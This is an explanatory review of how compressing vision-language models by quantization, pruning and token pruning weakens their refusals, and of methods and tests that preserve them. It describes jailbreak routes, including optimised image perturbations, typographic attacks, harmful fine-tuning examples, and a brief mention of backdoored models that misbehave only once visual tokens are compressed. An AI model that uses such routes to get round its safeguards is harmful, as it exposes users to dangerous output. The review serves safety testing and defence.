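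The model resisted 98.4 per cent of jailbreaks on average, compared with 49.5 per cent for LLaVA-1.5. This gain can't be attributed to the codebook alone, because the researchers also added a detector for harmful images. The detector assigns the encoder's summary of the whole image to one of 128 entries in a second codebook. To identify the harmful entries, the researchers used 50 example images from each harmful category and 500 neutral ones. If more than 60 per cent of the examples assigned to an entry belonged to one harmful category, they marked that entry as harmful. When a user's image matches a marked entry, the model refuses without running the backbone.

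The detector is responsible for most of the model's success with openly harmful images, such as those of guns or pornography. When asked to describe them, the model refused or otherwise avoided a toxic answer 75.9 per cent of the time, compared with 1.0 per cent for LLaVA-1.5. It wrongly flagged 3.6 per cent of neutral images.

It is harder to tell how much of the 98.4 per cent figure is due to the codebook and how much to the detector, because the paper reports no jailbreak test with the detector switched off. For optimised perturbations, the codebook is probably the main cause. A tiny change to a pixel often leaves a token closest to the same codebook entry, so the backbone receives exactly the same vector. The attack's optimisation stalled after about 250 steps against this model but kept improving against LLaVA-1.5. Attacks that don't use gradients might be less affected, but the researchers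 didn't test them.

The detector could have contributed more on MM-SafetyBench, where some images show weapons or other harmful objects. The model resisted 96.5 per cent of MM-SafetyBench attacks and 96.6 per cent of FigStep attacks. A difference in the backbone may also have helped. The paper names Llama-2-7B as the smaller model's backbone but cites the source for Vicuna, so it isn't clear whether the model shares LLaVA-1.5's backbone. To isolate the codebook's effect, researchers would need to run the same attacks on the same backbone with and without the codebook, keeping the detector off both times.

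### Testing the model that people will use

*Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that deployment software from NVIDIA, Intel and Tencent already offers token pruning. Some manipulated images and deliberately poisoned models cause misbehavior only when the software compresses the visual tokens, so a safety test that uses all the tokens can miss them.

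## What happened when several parts were compressed under one safety test?

Elluru and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison by compressing LLaVA-v1.6-13B in several ways and giving every version the same refusal test. The model genuinely refused 39.0 per cent of harmful requests before compression, 33.9 per cent with 4-bit weights, and 22.0 per cent after the pruning method Wanda set half of its weights to zero. The researchers also pruned separate groups of components, including the projector alone. But those groups don't seem to have included the image encoder, so the results don't show whether compressing it does more harm than compressing the backbone.

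### Matched pairs and a low starting point

The test, VLMSafe-420, has 420 pairs of inputs, each with one harmful and one harmless input. In 226 pairs, the image stays the same and the words change, for example from a question about what the objects in the image are to one about how to hurt someone with them. In 150 pairs, the question stays the same and the image changes. The other 44 pairs match a typographic attack with a harmless image. The test items cover 38 categories of harm, and 50 of them follow the structure of JailbreakBench, an established set of harmful requests.

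Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, sorted the answers to the harmful inputs into genuine refusals, failures (broken output) and compliance. The published percentages leave out the harmless inputs, so they don't show whether compression also changed how often the tested model refused those.

The original model scores only 39.0 per cent, mainly because a plain description of a harmful picture counts as compliance. LLaVA, like most of the models that Li and colleagues tested, seldom refuses a harmless question about a harmful picture.

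If LLaVA refused none of the 150 pictures, it must have refused about 61 per cent of the other 270 items. That rate would fall to 53 per cent with 4-bit weights and 34 per cent with half of the weights removed. The published results combine the three types of item, so it isn't possible to check this assumption or to see whether compression reduced refusals of typed requests less than refusals of harmful images.

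### Pruning against 4-bit weights

The 4-bit version uses NF4, a format whose 16 values are closer together near zero, where most weights lie. All figures are percentages.

| Version | Genuine refusal | Compliance | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.0 | 61.0 | 0.0 |
| 4-bit weights (NF4) | 33.9 | 64.2 | 1.9 |
| 10% of weights removed (Wanda) | 37.0 | 61.6 | 1.4 |
| 20% removed | 35.6 | 62.3 | 2.1 |
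| 30% removed | 31.7 | 64.4 | 3.8 |
| 50% removed | 22.0 | 56.1 | 22.0 |

Up to 30 per cent sparsity, genuine refusals fall gradually by 7.3 percentage points, and broken output and compliance rise by similar amounts. Between 30 and 50 per cent, broken output jumps from 3.8 to 22.0 per cent and harmful compliance falls below its original level. Excluding broken output, however, the compliant share of answers rises from 61 to 72 per cent, so the fall in overall compliance does not show that heavy pruning made the model safer.

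That calculation counts all incoherent output as failure. Under the narrower definition in the paper's appendix, which covers only incoherent refusals, the heavily pruned model produced refusals, coherent or not, for 44.0 per cent of the requests. That is a higher rate than the original model's, but half of those refusals were incoherent. On this reading, pruning would have damaged the model's ability to write a refusal more than its tendency to refuse. The published totals fit both readings, which have quite different implications for safety.

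The abstract of the March 2026 version says that pruning sharply reduces genuine refusals. The abstract of the version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, says instead that pruning and quantization cause "distinct degradations", and it gives no new numbers.

### How much could be chance?

With only 420 items, some of these differences could come from the choice of items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a percentage as

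SE = √(p · (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the share refused and n the number of items. For 39.0 per cent of 420 items, it is 2.4 points. If two versions answered separate samples of items, the standard error of the difference between them would be

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

and the 95 per cent range would extend 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference. Applied to the table above, the formulas give these ranges:

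| Comparison | Difference in genuine refusal (points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Original and 50% pruned | 17.0 | 10.9 to 23.1 |
| 4-bit and 50% pruned | 11.9 | 5.9 to 17.9 |
| Original and 4-bit | 5.1 | −1.4 to 11.6 |
| 4-bit and 30% pruned | 2.2 | −4.1 to 8.5 |

Pruning half of the weights clearly did more harm than 4-bit quantization. The loss from quantization is less certain, and the results don't show a clear difference between 4-bit quantization and 30 per cent sparsity.

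These ranges are probably too wide, because every version answered the same items. Miller recommends a paired method, which calculates the error from the change on each item. The 4-bit model refused about 21 fewer items than the original. If it lost 21 refusals and gained none, the range would be about 3 to 7 points, and the loss would be clear. If it lost 80 and gained 59, the range would include zero. The totals don't show which case is closer to the truth. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired method to more than two models, which would suit the six versions here.

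The error could also be larger if requests in the same category resemble one another, because 420 similar items would carry less information than 420 unrelated ones. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error. Some of the percentages also don't match any whole number of refusals out of 420: 155 refusals would be 36.9 per cent and 156 would be 37.1, but the table has 37.0. The researchers may have averaged repeated runs or left out some items.

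### Why the projector had the highest score

Elluru and colleagues used activation patching to find the components that matter for refusal. On the harmful half of each pair, they replaced one component's output with the output saved from the harmless half, then measured the gap between the model's scores for refusal words such as "Sorry" and compliance words such as "Sure". A recovery score is usually

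recovery = (gap after patching − gap on harmful input) ÷ (gap on harmless input − gap on harmful input)

so 0 means that the patch changed nothing and 1 means that the model behaved as if the whole input were harmless. The projector had the highest score, 0.461. Next came the attention blocks of layers 13 and 14 (0.442 and 0.439) and the feed-forward block of layer 17 (0.366).

This looks like evidence that safety depends heavily on the projector. But the projector's score follows almost entirely from the design of the benchmark. In the 226 text pairs, both halves have the same image, so the saved projector output is identical to the one it replaces and the recovery must be 0. In the other 194 pairs, only the image differs. The backbone receives the image solely through the projector, so replacing the projector's output replaces the whole difference between the two inputs, and the recovery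 must be 1. The average is

(226 × 0 + 194 × 1) ÷ 420 = 0.462

which is almost exactly the published score. The calculation assumes that the researchers averaged over all the pairs and replaced every visual token, and that the typographic pairs share the same typed words. If so, any model that receives images only through a projector would get this score, however it decides what to refuse.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the general problem. A patched component's output already includes the effects of everything before it, so patching can't separate the projector's own effect from the encoder's.

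The scores for the backbone's middle layers are more informative, because nothing in the benchmark fixes them in advance. A separate measurement also points to those layers. The researchers converted the model's internal state after each layer, h, into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last:

P(refusal) = sum over refusal words of softmax(W_U · norm(h))

where W_U is the matrix that normally produces the model's word scores. On harmful inputs, the probability of a refusal word was 0.05 per cent at layer 12, 1.4 per cent at layer 16 and 19.6 per cent by layer 37. On harmless inputs it stayed below 2.5 per cent throughout.

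Even a component that carries an essential signal may be hard to damage by compression. Suppose a harmful picture gives the projector's output a strength of 4 along a direction the backbone associates with danger, and a harmless picture gives 0. Patching replaces the 4 with 0, but pruning might reduce it only to 3.5, which could still be enough for a refusal. Wang and colleagues found a similar tolerance in ordinary ability, where storing the projector's weights at about one bit each hardly changed most scores.

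### Pruning one group at a time

Elluru and colleagues then pruned different groups of components to 50 per cent sparsity and repeated the refusal test. The table also shows the loss of genuine refusals, in percentage points, divided by the number of components in the group.

| Components pruned | Number | Genuine refusal (%) | Failure (%) | Compliance (%) | Loss per component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
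| Projector | 1 | 35.8 | 1.0 | 63.2 | 3.2 |
| Highest patching scores | 30 | 32.5 | 2.1 | 65.4 | 0.22 |
| Random sets, average of ten | 30 | 32.6 | 2.2 | 65.2 | 0.21 |
| All the others | 51 | 27.7 | 12.6 | 59.7 | 0.22 |

Pruning the projector left the most refusals, but it was also by far the smallest change. The projector has about 31 million weights, while each attention block in this backbone has about 105 million and each feed-forward block about 212 million. The projector appears unusually sensitive for its size, but the evidence is weak because its 3.2-point loss is only about 13 items and could be due to chance.

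The 30 components with the highest scores were no more important than 30 chosen at random. Pruning the other 51 eliminated more refusals, but only in proportion to their number. So the patching scores didn't predict which components would cause the most harm when pruned, possibly because other components take over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which backup components replaced about 70 per cent of what a disabled one had contributed. Wanda also keeps the weights with the largest effect on its sample data, so a pruned component may still function mostly as before.

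The results fit Elluru and colleagues' conclusion that refusal depends on a pathway spread across the middle layers, which survives selective damage but not heavy pruning everywhere. The large increase in broken output after pruning the 51 lower-ranked components is harder to interpret, because the random sets contained only 30. Random sets of 51 would show whether those components are especially important for coherent language or whether the model lost too many weights.

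### Was the image encoder included?

The encoder was almost certainly absent from both the ranking and the group tests. The groups of 30 and 51 total 81 components, which matches the backbone's 40 layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block, plus the projector. The encoder's 24 layers would have added 48 more. Every component the paper names in its ranking is a backbone block or the projector, and the appendix on the safety experiments lists no encoder components.

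It is less clear whether the researchers compressed the encoder in the main comparison of Wanda and NF4. The losses from the two groups give a rough clue:

30 highest-scoring components: 39.0 − 32.5 = 6.5 points

other 51 components: 39.0 − 27.7 = 11.3 points

Together they total 17.8 points, compared with 17.0 when the researchers pruned the whole model to the same sparsity. Either the researchers left the encoder unpruned in that run too, or pruning it eliminated few additional refusals.

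This reasoning assumes that losses from different parts add up, which is roughly true of ordinary ability. In the 1-bit tests by Wang and colleagues, compressing the encoder and backbone together caused a loss in MME Perception scores equal to 82 to 113 per cent of the sum of the separate losses, depending on the model. But if we treat the four results as independent, the refusal calculation has a sampling error of nearly 9 points in either direction, which could easily hide a moderate effect from the encoder.

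### Compressing the vision side, without a refusal test

Elluru and colleagues did compress the encoder and projector in another part of the study, where they asked BLIP-VQA, LLaVA and Qwen3-VL-2B ordinary questions about pictures. The uncompressed models could answer all 426 questions about colour and all 246 about size.

The researchers first checked whether the same components mattered before and after compression. They ranked the components in each part by importance, then divided the number that appeared in both versions' lists by the number that appeared in either. A score of 1 means identical lists. These are the results for LLaVA:

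| Method | Part | Overlap, most important components | Overlap, least important components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | Encoder | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| 4-bit | Projector | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Wanda | Encoder | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Wanda | Projector | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The researchers say quantization changes the model's circuits (the sets of connected components that produce an answer), while pruning mostly preserves them. In the encoder, the table supports this only for the least important components. Quantization preserved slightly more of the most important ones than pruning did. Quantization rounds the weights, changing almost all of them a little, which can move a component of borderline importance across the cut-off without affecting the most important ones.

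They also compared the features inside each model, such as a pattern of activity for a particular colour. A crosscoder, a small network trained on both the original and compressed versions, finds features that the two share and gives each feature a vector in each version. Suppose the vector for "red" is (1, 0) before pruning and (0.3, 0.4) afterwards. Its length has halved, and its cosine similarity to the original is 0.6, so the feature is weaker and rotated. Pruning often weakened and rotated features in this way, while the features that survived quantization stayed better aligned. The results were similar when the researchers compressed only the encoder or only the connecting module of BLIP-VQA.

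A rotated feature could plausibly weaken refusal. If the vector for a weapon changes direction, the backbone may no longer connect it with danger. Unfamiliar visual tokens seem to weaken refusal in a similar way after an early exit. But this part of the study didn't measure refusal.

### Disabling neurons in each part

No later study appears to have compressed the encoder and backbone separately and measured refusal. Das and colleagues quantized the parts separately but tested only ordinary ability. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2025) also compared the parts of two models on ordinary ability, switching off neurons in each part until the model failed.

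They ranked the neurons by how strongly they responded to photographs of ten kinds of object. For InstructBLIP, they also considered how much each neuron affected the model's error. Then they switched off neurons from the top of the list and asked the model to describe new photographs. They measured how far its language departed from normal and how well its descriptions matched the photographs.

| Model | Part | Neurons switched off before failure | Kind of failure |
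|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Backbone | 4–5 | empty or meaningless output |
| | Projector | 2,500–4,000 (61–97%) | fluent but wrong description |
| | Encoder | 17,500–30,000 (17–30%) | fluent but wrong description |
| InstructBLIP-7B | Backbone | 1,000–14,400 | meaningless output |
| | Query module | 30–150 (0.3–1.6%) | fluent but wrong description |
| | Encoder | 20,000–62,500 (8–26%) | fluent but wrong description |

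Lu and colleagues conclude that the backbone is the main weak point. That is clearly true of LLaVA, which collapsed when just four neurons were switched off, two near the start of the backbone and two near the end. In InstructBLIP, it took far fewer neurons to disable the query module, which connects the encoder to the backbone, though the model could still write fluently. The most fragile part therefore depends on the model's design and on what counts as failure.

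The experiment targeted the most active neurons, so it gives little evidence about how ordinary compression would compare. Switching off equal numbers of randomly chosen backbone neurons had almost no effect. Wanda would also tend to protect weights that receive very strong signals.

VLMSafe-420 could exaggerate the harm from compressing the encoder unless the judge also checks whether the answer matches the picture. Damage to the backbone can produce gibberish, which the test counts separately, but damage to the encoder can produce a fluent description of the wrong thing. If a model with a badly compressed encoder describes a rifle against a wall as a broom, the scoring rules count the answer as harmful compliance because it is coherent and isn't a refusal.

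## How can a model be compressed without losing its refusals?

The easiest precaution is to compress only the language backbone, which is already common practice. This leaves the visual tokens unchanged, but the backbone can still lose refusals. Two methods for protecting those refusals, Critical Weight Protection and Q-resafe, have worked in text-only models, but their main settings protect or retrain 60 per cent of the weights. Neither has a published test with images, so a developer still has to test each compressed model's refusals.

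### Leaving the vision pathway at 16 bits

The backbone has 95.4 per cent of LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna's weights, so storing only that part at 4 bits reduces the model to

0.25 × 95.4% + 4.6% = 28.5%

of its original size, compared with 25 per cent if every part is at 4 bits. For those 3.5 points, the developer gets an encoder that works exactly as before, so compression can't blur a weapon or make writing in an image harder to read. The precaution costs more in small models. LLaVA-OV-0.5B has 38.6 per cent of its weights in the encoder, and leaving those at 16 bits keeps the model at about 54 per cent of its original size.

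The official documentation of quantization tools gives much the same advice. vLLM is a widely used program for running language models. Its project's guide, *Quantizing Multimodal Vision-Language Models*, leaves the encoder uncompressed in most examples because compressing it brings little benefit, and the sample recipe skips the projector too. Red Hat's *Multimodal model quantization support through LLM Compressor* (2025) also skips the vision side, because it is small and support for speeding up quantized encoders is limited.

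Published models follow the same pattern. The model-hosting company FriendliAI lists a 4-bit version of Qwen3-VL-8B that keeps the encoder and projector at 16 bits. The files shrink only from 16.3 to 6.7 gigabytes, or 41 per cent of the original size, partly because the layer that produces the word scores also stays at 16 bits.

Developers make these choices for size, speed and accuracy, not for safety. Red Hat reports that Llama 3.2 Vision 11B scored 42.1 on MMMU after 4-bit quantization, up from 41.4, but gives no refusal results. The sample data are also ordinary. Red Hat's recipe uses 512 photographs from a public collection. The Qwen3-VL-8B release uses 128 text-only chats, on the grounds that only language layers are quantized, but those layers also process visual tokens. vLLM's *Qwen3.5 NVFP4A16 Vision-Language Example* uses no sample data at all. None of these recipes gives the software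 a way to identify which weights the model needs to refuse.

### Keeping critical weights at higher precision

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* describes a way to find those weights. The researchers measure how sensitive the model's loss (its error on a set of example answers) is to each weight θ, once on harmful requests and once on ordinary instructions. The score is the difference:

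SafeScore(θ) = I_safe(θ) − β · I_general(θ)

Each I is the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the weight, averaged over 128 examples. In the main experiments, β was 1. The researchers compute a similar score for fairness, add the two, and keep the 60 per cent of weights with the highest totals at 16 bits. They store the rest at 4 bits with AWQ.

Suppose one weight has a safety sensitivity of 5 and a general sensitivity of 1, and another has 8 and 9. Subtracting general from safety sensitivity gives scores of 4 and −1, so the method protects the first weight, although the second has more influence on safety. Squaring the gradient also removes its sign, so a high score shows that a weight affects the answers to harmful requests, but not whether it helps the model refuse.

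The table shows the percentage of harmful requests from MultiJail, a multilingual test, that received safe answers. The ordinary-ability column instead shows the percentage of the model's answers that a judge preferred to those of an older model.

| Model | Version | Safe, English | Safe, Korean | Ordinary ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16-bit | 83.3 | 15.2 | 66.8 |
| | 4-bit | 80.6 | 9.6 | 72.1 |
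| | 4-bit, 60% protected | 90.3 | 66.1 | 74.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 16-bit | 92.9 | 50.9 | 60.2 |
| | 4-bit | 93.7 | 45.3 | 59.1 |
| | 4-bit, 60% protected | 92.5 | 54.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 16-bit | 87.1 | 81.3 | 70.7 |
| | 4-bit | 87.7 | 80.2 | 76.5 |
| | 4-bit, 60% protected | 88.6 | 90.1 | 75.0 |

In English, 4-bit quantization had done little damage, so there was little to repair. The largest gain was in Korean, where Llama's share of safe answers rose to more than four times the original model's. This is surprising because protecting weights should bring a model closer to the original. Something other than preserving existing refusals must be involved, and it might not carry over to another model.

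The method also gives up much of the memory that quantization was supposed to save. If a share k of the weights stays at 16 bits, the average is

bits per weight = 16k + 4(1 − k)

which is 11.2 bits for k = 0.6, or 70 per cent of the original size. Protecting 40 per cent of the weights gives 55 per cent of the original size, and protecting 20 per cent gives 40, before counting the record of which weights are which. On Llama, protecting only 20 per cent still lowered attack success on another English test from 6.1 to 4.8 per cent, but accuracy on multiple-choice safety questions fell by 2.7 points.

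Plain 8-bit storage takes about half the original memory, less than protecting 60 or even 40 per cent of the weights. In the same study, the 8-bit method LLM.int8() kept all three models within about 2 points of their original safety scores in both English and Korean. A developer who has memory for 11 bits per weight would do better to try 8 bits everywhere first.

### Retraining the quantized model

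Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, repair a model after quantization and keep it at low precision. They score each weight by its size times its gradient,

Iᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ · ∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ|

where L is the negative log-probability of the response. This is the SNIP score, which other researchers use for pruning. Unlike the previous rule, it doesn't penalise weights that also matter for ordinary tasks.

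They then give the same prompts to the original and the quantized model. The original's answer, y⁺, becomes the preferred one and the quantized model's answer, y⁻, the rejected one, so nobody has to label anything by hand. Training minimises

−log σ( β · log[p_new(y⁺) ÷ p_old(y⁺)] − β · log[p_new(y⁻) ÷ p_old(y⁻)] )

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, p_old is the quantized model's probability before the repair and p_new its probability during it. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. Only the highest-scoring weights change. The software recalculates the scores every 1,000 steps and rounds the changes back to the low-bit format.

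The results below are for Llama-2-7B-Chat at 4 bits, trained on ordinary conversations. MT-Bench scores general ability out of 10.

| Weights updated | Attack success (%) | MT-Bench | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2 | 6.4 | – |
| 20% | 13.9 | 6.6 | 0.5 |
| 40% | 5.5 | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| 60% | 1.8 | 7.1 | 1.2 |
| 100% | 1.6 | 7.3 | 2.1 |

The original model had an attack success rate of 0.3 per cent and an MT-Bench score of 6.65, so the repair recovered nearly all of the lost safety without reducing ability. However, rounding may not have caused most of the loss. The 42.2 per cent rate almost matches the result for QLoRA, which fine-tunes the model as well as quantizing it, and QLoRA's rate was nearly as high at 8 bits (41.7 per cent) as at 4 bits.

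Choosing the weights seems to matter less than the training. When Chen and colleagues applied the same kind of preference training to the QLoRA model without selecting weights, attack success fell to 2.4 per cent, the same as with Q-resafe. With selection, the process took 1.2 GPU hours instead of 3.8.

Another version needs no training and keeps the critical weights at 16 bits. For Llama at a high sampling temperature, which makes the choice of words more random, attack success rose from 29.8 per cent to 37.1 per cent after 4-bit AWQ, but only to 30.6 per cent with the critical weights protected. This worked well, but it has the same memory problem as Critical Weight Protection if it also protects 60 per cent of the weights, the default in the paper.

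### What an image version would need

Both methods could run on the backbone of a vision-language model, but the examples used to score and train it would have to include images. They should cover typed harmful requests, harmful requests written inside images, and harmful pictures with neutral questions, each paired with a correct refusal. *Hierarchical Safety Realignment* has already used harmful image requests paired with refusals to choose which pruned weights to restore.

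The original model's own answers aren't a good enough source of refusals. In tests by Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused only 62 per cent of harmful pictures paired with a neutral question. If a developer used Q-resafe's recipe on those pictures, more than a third of the preferred answers would not be refusals, and the repair could teach the compressed model to comply. The developer would need to filter the answers or take them from a safer model, as Chen and colleagues suggest doing when the original is unavailable.

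A few harmful examples in the fine-tuning data can greatly weaken a model's safety. Chen and colleagues tested three quantization methods that involve fine-tuning. When they used just ten harmful requests with harmful answers, the success rate of attacks on Llama rose to between 71 and 85 per cent.

The data also need harmless examples, or the model may learn to refuse any picture that contains a knife. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains models to refuse harmful requests to locate people or objects in pictures. Its training data include harmful requests paired with refusals, harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, and ordinary tasks. Removing the similar harmless requests caused one type of failure, and removing the ordinary tasks caused another. The training changed only the language model, so a developer could use a similar mixture to repair a compressed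 backbone without changing the encoder.

### Giving some tokens more protection from rounding

Another approach is to reduce rounding errors for the tokens that matter most. *Fine-Grained Post-Training Quantization for Large Vision Language Models* (Xiang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this without changing the number of bits.

Before rounding, their software multiplies each column of a weight matrix by a scale and divides the matching input by the same scale. The exact product stays the same, but the rounding errors change. The software looks for the scales E that minimise

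Σᵢ λᵢ · ‖rounded output for token i − exact output for token i‖²

where λᵢ is the importance of token i. To find λᵢ, the researchers move the input gradually from its rounded value to its exact value and add up how much each token contributes to the gap between the original and quantized models. They clip extreme values so that a few tokens don't dominate.

Suppose one set of scales gives squared errors of 1 on a token showing a weapon and 3 on a background token, while another gives 2 and 1. If both tokens are equally important, the second set has the lower total error (3 versus 4). If the weapon token has an importance of 0.8 and the background token 0.2, the first set has the lower weighted total (1.4 versus 1.8).

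When quantized to 3-bit weights with the newer method, LLaVA-OneVision-7B averaged 72.0 per cent on five tasks. It averaged 70.4 per cent with an earlier method that gives all visual tokens one importance and all text tokens another, and 73.4 per cent at full precision. The newer method's gains over the earlier one were only 0.1 points for InternVL2-8B and 0.15 points for Qwen2-VL-7B. It adds about two minutes to the time needed to quantize an 8-billion-parameter model.

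These importance values are designed to preserve accuracy, because they come from 128 ordinary images with captions and measure the general error in the model's output. A token that matters little for describing a photograph can still be essential for refusing a request about it. Xiang and colleagues' method could be adapted to use harmful images and measure the change in the probability of a refusal, but that would be a new method and would need its own tests.

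A fixed rule such as "protect the text more than the image" wouldn't be a reliable substitute for sensitivity scores. *Activation Outliers Matter* (2026) reports that the vision side was more sensitive than the language side when models were trained with very-low-bit numbers, the reverse of earlier results for models quantized after training. Giving sensitive layers more bits isn't necessarily the best way to use the scores. When Kang and colleagues assigned layers 2, 3 or 4 bits according to their sensitivity, accuracy was lower than when they kept every layer at 3 bits and used the same scores to decide how thoroughly to search for good rounding settings.

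### Is safety concentrated enough to protect?

The case for protecting a few weights is strongest for typed requests, where refusal depends partly on about a hundred neurons. *Hierarchical Safety Realignment* also recovered about a quarter of Qwen2.5-VL's lost safety by restoring a tiny share of the pruned weights.

But most of the loss remained after that repair, and the components that Elluru and colleagues ranked highest were no more important than random ones. In Q-resafe, updating 20 per cent of the weights was much less effective than updating 60 per cent. Refusal of harmful pictures seems to be spread even more widely across the model, so protecting a small part of it is least likely to preserve those refusals.

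Retraining on images therefore looks more promising than protecting selected weights, since it can adjust many weights slightly. Protecting whole layers is still worth trying, because Red Hat's *Supported model compression workflows* lists support for several quantization schemes in one model. Keeping 8 of 32 equal-sized layers at 8 bits and the rest at 4 would average only 5 bits per weight. The middle layers are the natural choice, but a developer should also test a version that protects 8 random layers instead. If both versions keep the same number of refusals, the benefit came from the extra bits and not from which layers received them.

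Other kinds of compression need different repairs, such as restoring background tokens after token pruning or retraining the backbone on the output of an early-exit layer.

### A filter in front of the model

A separate filter doesn't rely on the compressed model's own refusals. *LiteLMGuard* (Nakka, Dani and colleagues, 2025) presents a text classifier with 15 million weights, small enough for a phone, that classifies whether the language model should answer the user's prompt. It took about 135 milliseconds on average across three phones.

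The researchers tested it with seven small language models, using direct harmful requests and two kinds of jailbreak. They measured

reduction = 1 − (unsafe responses with the filter ÷ unsafe responses without it)

and found an average of at least 87 per cent. If a model gave unsafe answers to 80 of 100 harmful requests, the filter would leave about 10. It should even work on a model that someone has deliberately altered to misbehave once quantized, since the filter never consults the model.

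Nakka and colleagues also report that the filter classified 94 per cent of prompts correctly, but those prompts were all harmful, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. The filter's 97.75 per cent accuracy on the researchers' own balanced dataset is a better guide to false alarms. It could do worse on unfamiliar harmless requests that sound dangerous.

The filter's main weakness for a vision-language model is that it reads only text. It would probably stop a typed harmful request, even one accompanied by an optimised perturbation, but it would miss a neutral question about a harmful picture or a typographic attack whose typed part is harmless. Software that reads text in images could extract the words in a typographic attack for the filter to check. Harmful pictures need an image classifier, such as the detector in *Q-MLLM*, or a filter that checks the model's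 answer. The larger guard models that Nakka and colleagues used for comparison have at least 7 billion weights, too many for most phones.

A filter adds to the model's refusals but doesn't replace them. A filter that misses 13 per cent of harmful requests and a model that answers 20 per cent of them would together let through 2.6 per cent if their errors were independent. The real figure is probably higher, because a well-disguised request may get past both.

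### Testing a compressed release

The test should use the exact configuration people will run, including number formats, cache precision, token pruning, image resolution, system prompt and sampling settings. Sampling settings alone can matter more than compression. Before any quantization, Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rate was 0.3 per cent in Chen and colleagues' standard test but 18 to 30 per cent when they varied the sampling settings. If the release includes a filter, developers should test with it on and off, since the filter can hide a loss of refusals in the model.

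The original and compressed models should receive the same requests, covering the same harms in each form where possible.

| Kind of input | What to send | What else to check |
|---|---|---|
| Typed request | The request alone, with a blank image and with an ordinary photograph | Whether adding an image changes the result |
| Harmful picture | The picture with a neutral question | Whether the model can identify what the picture shows |
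| Typographic attack | The same request written inside an image | Whether the model can transcribe it |
| Optimised perturbation | Attack images computed for the original, and new ones computed for the compressed model | Whether the new attack succeeds where the old one fails |

A judge should sort each answer into genuine refusal, harmful compliance, harmless answer or broken output, and people should check a sample. Developers should then count the changes separately for each kind of input, because an average can hide them. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) reports such changes well, although it studies further training instead of compression. One model got 293 of 650 questions right before training and the same number after, but 19 answers had changed from right to wrong and 19 from wrong to right.

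If b is the number of refusals lost, c the number gained and n the number of requests, the standard error of the change in the refusal rate is

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

With 19 refusals lost and 19 gained out of 650, the standard error of the net change is 0.95 percentage points, so the 95 per cent range is about 1.9 points either side of zero. The conditional flip rate requires a separate count of only the lost refusals that became harmful compliance. Even zero flips among 300 previously refused requests would be compatible with a true rate of about 1 per cent.

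The same comparison should include harmless requests that sound dangerous and harmless questions about disturbing pictures, to catch a model that has kept its refusals only by refusing too much. The compressed model's refusal rate on these should be compared with the original's, because uncompressed models also refuse some harmless questions. In Li and colleagues' tests, nine of ten uncompressed models refused up to 26 per cent of harmless questions when a harmful picture came with them, compared with less than 7 per cent without an image.

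If the compressed model fails the refusal test, developers can return the backbone, the encoder and the cache to 16 bits one at a time and repeat the test. They can then use the extra memory for the component that restores the most refusals at 16 bits.
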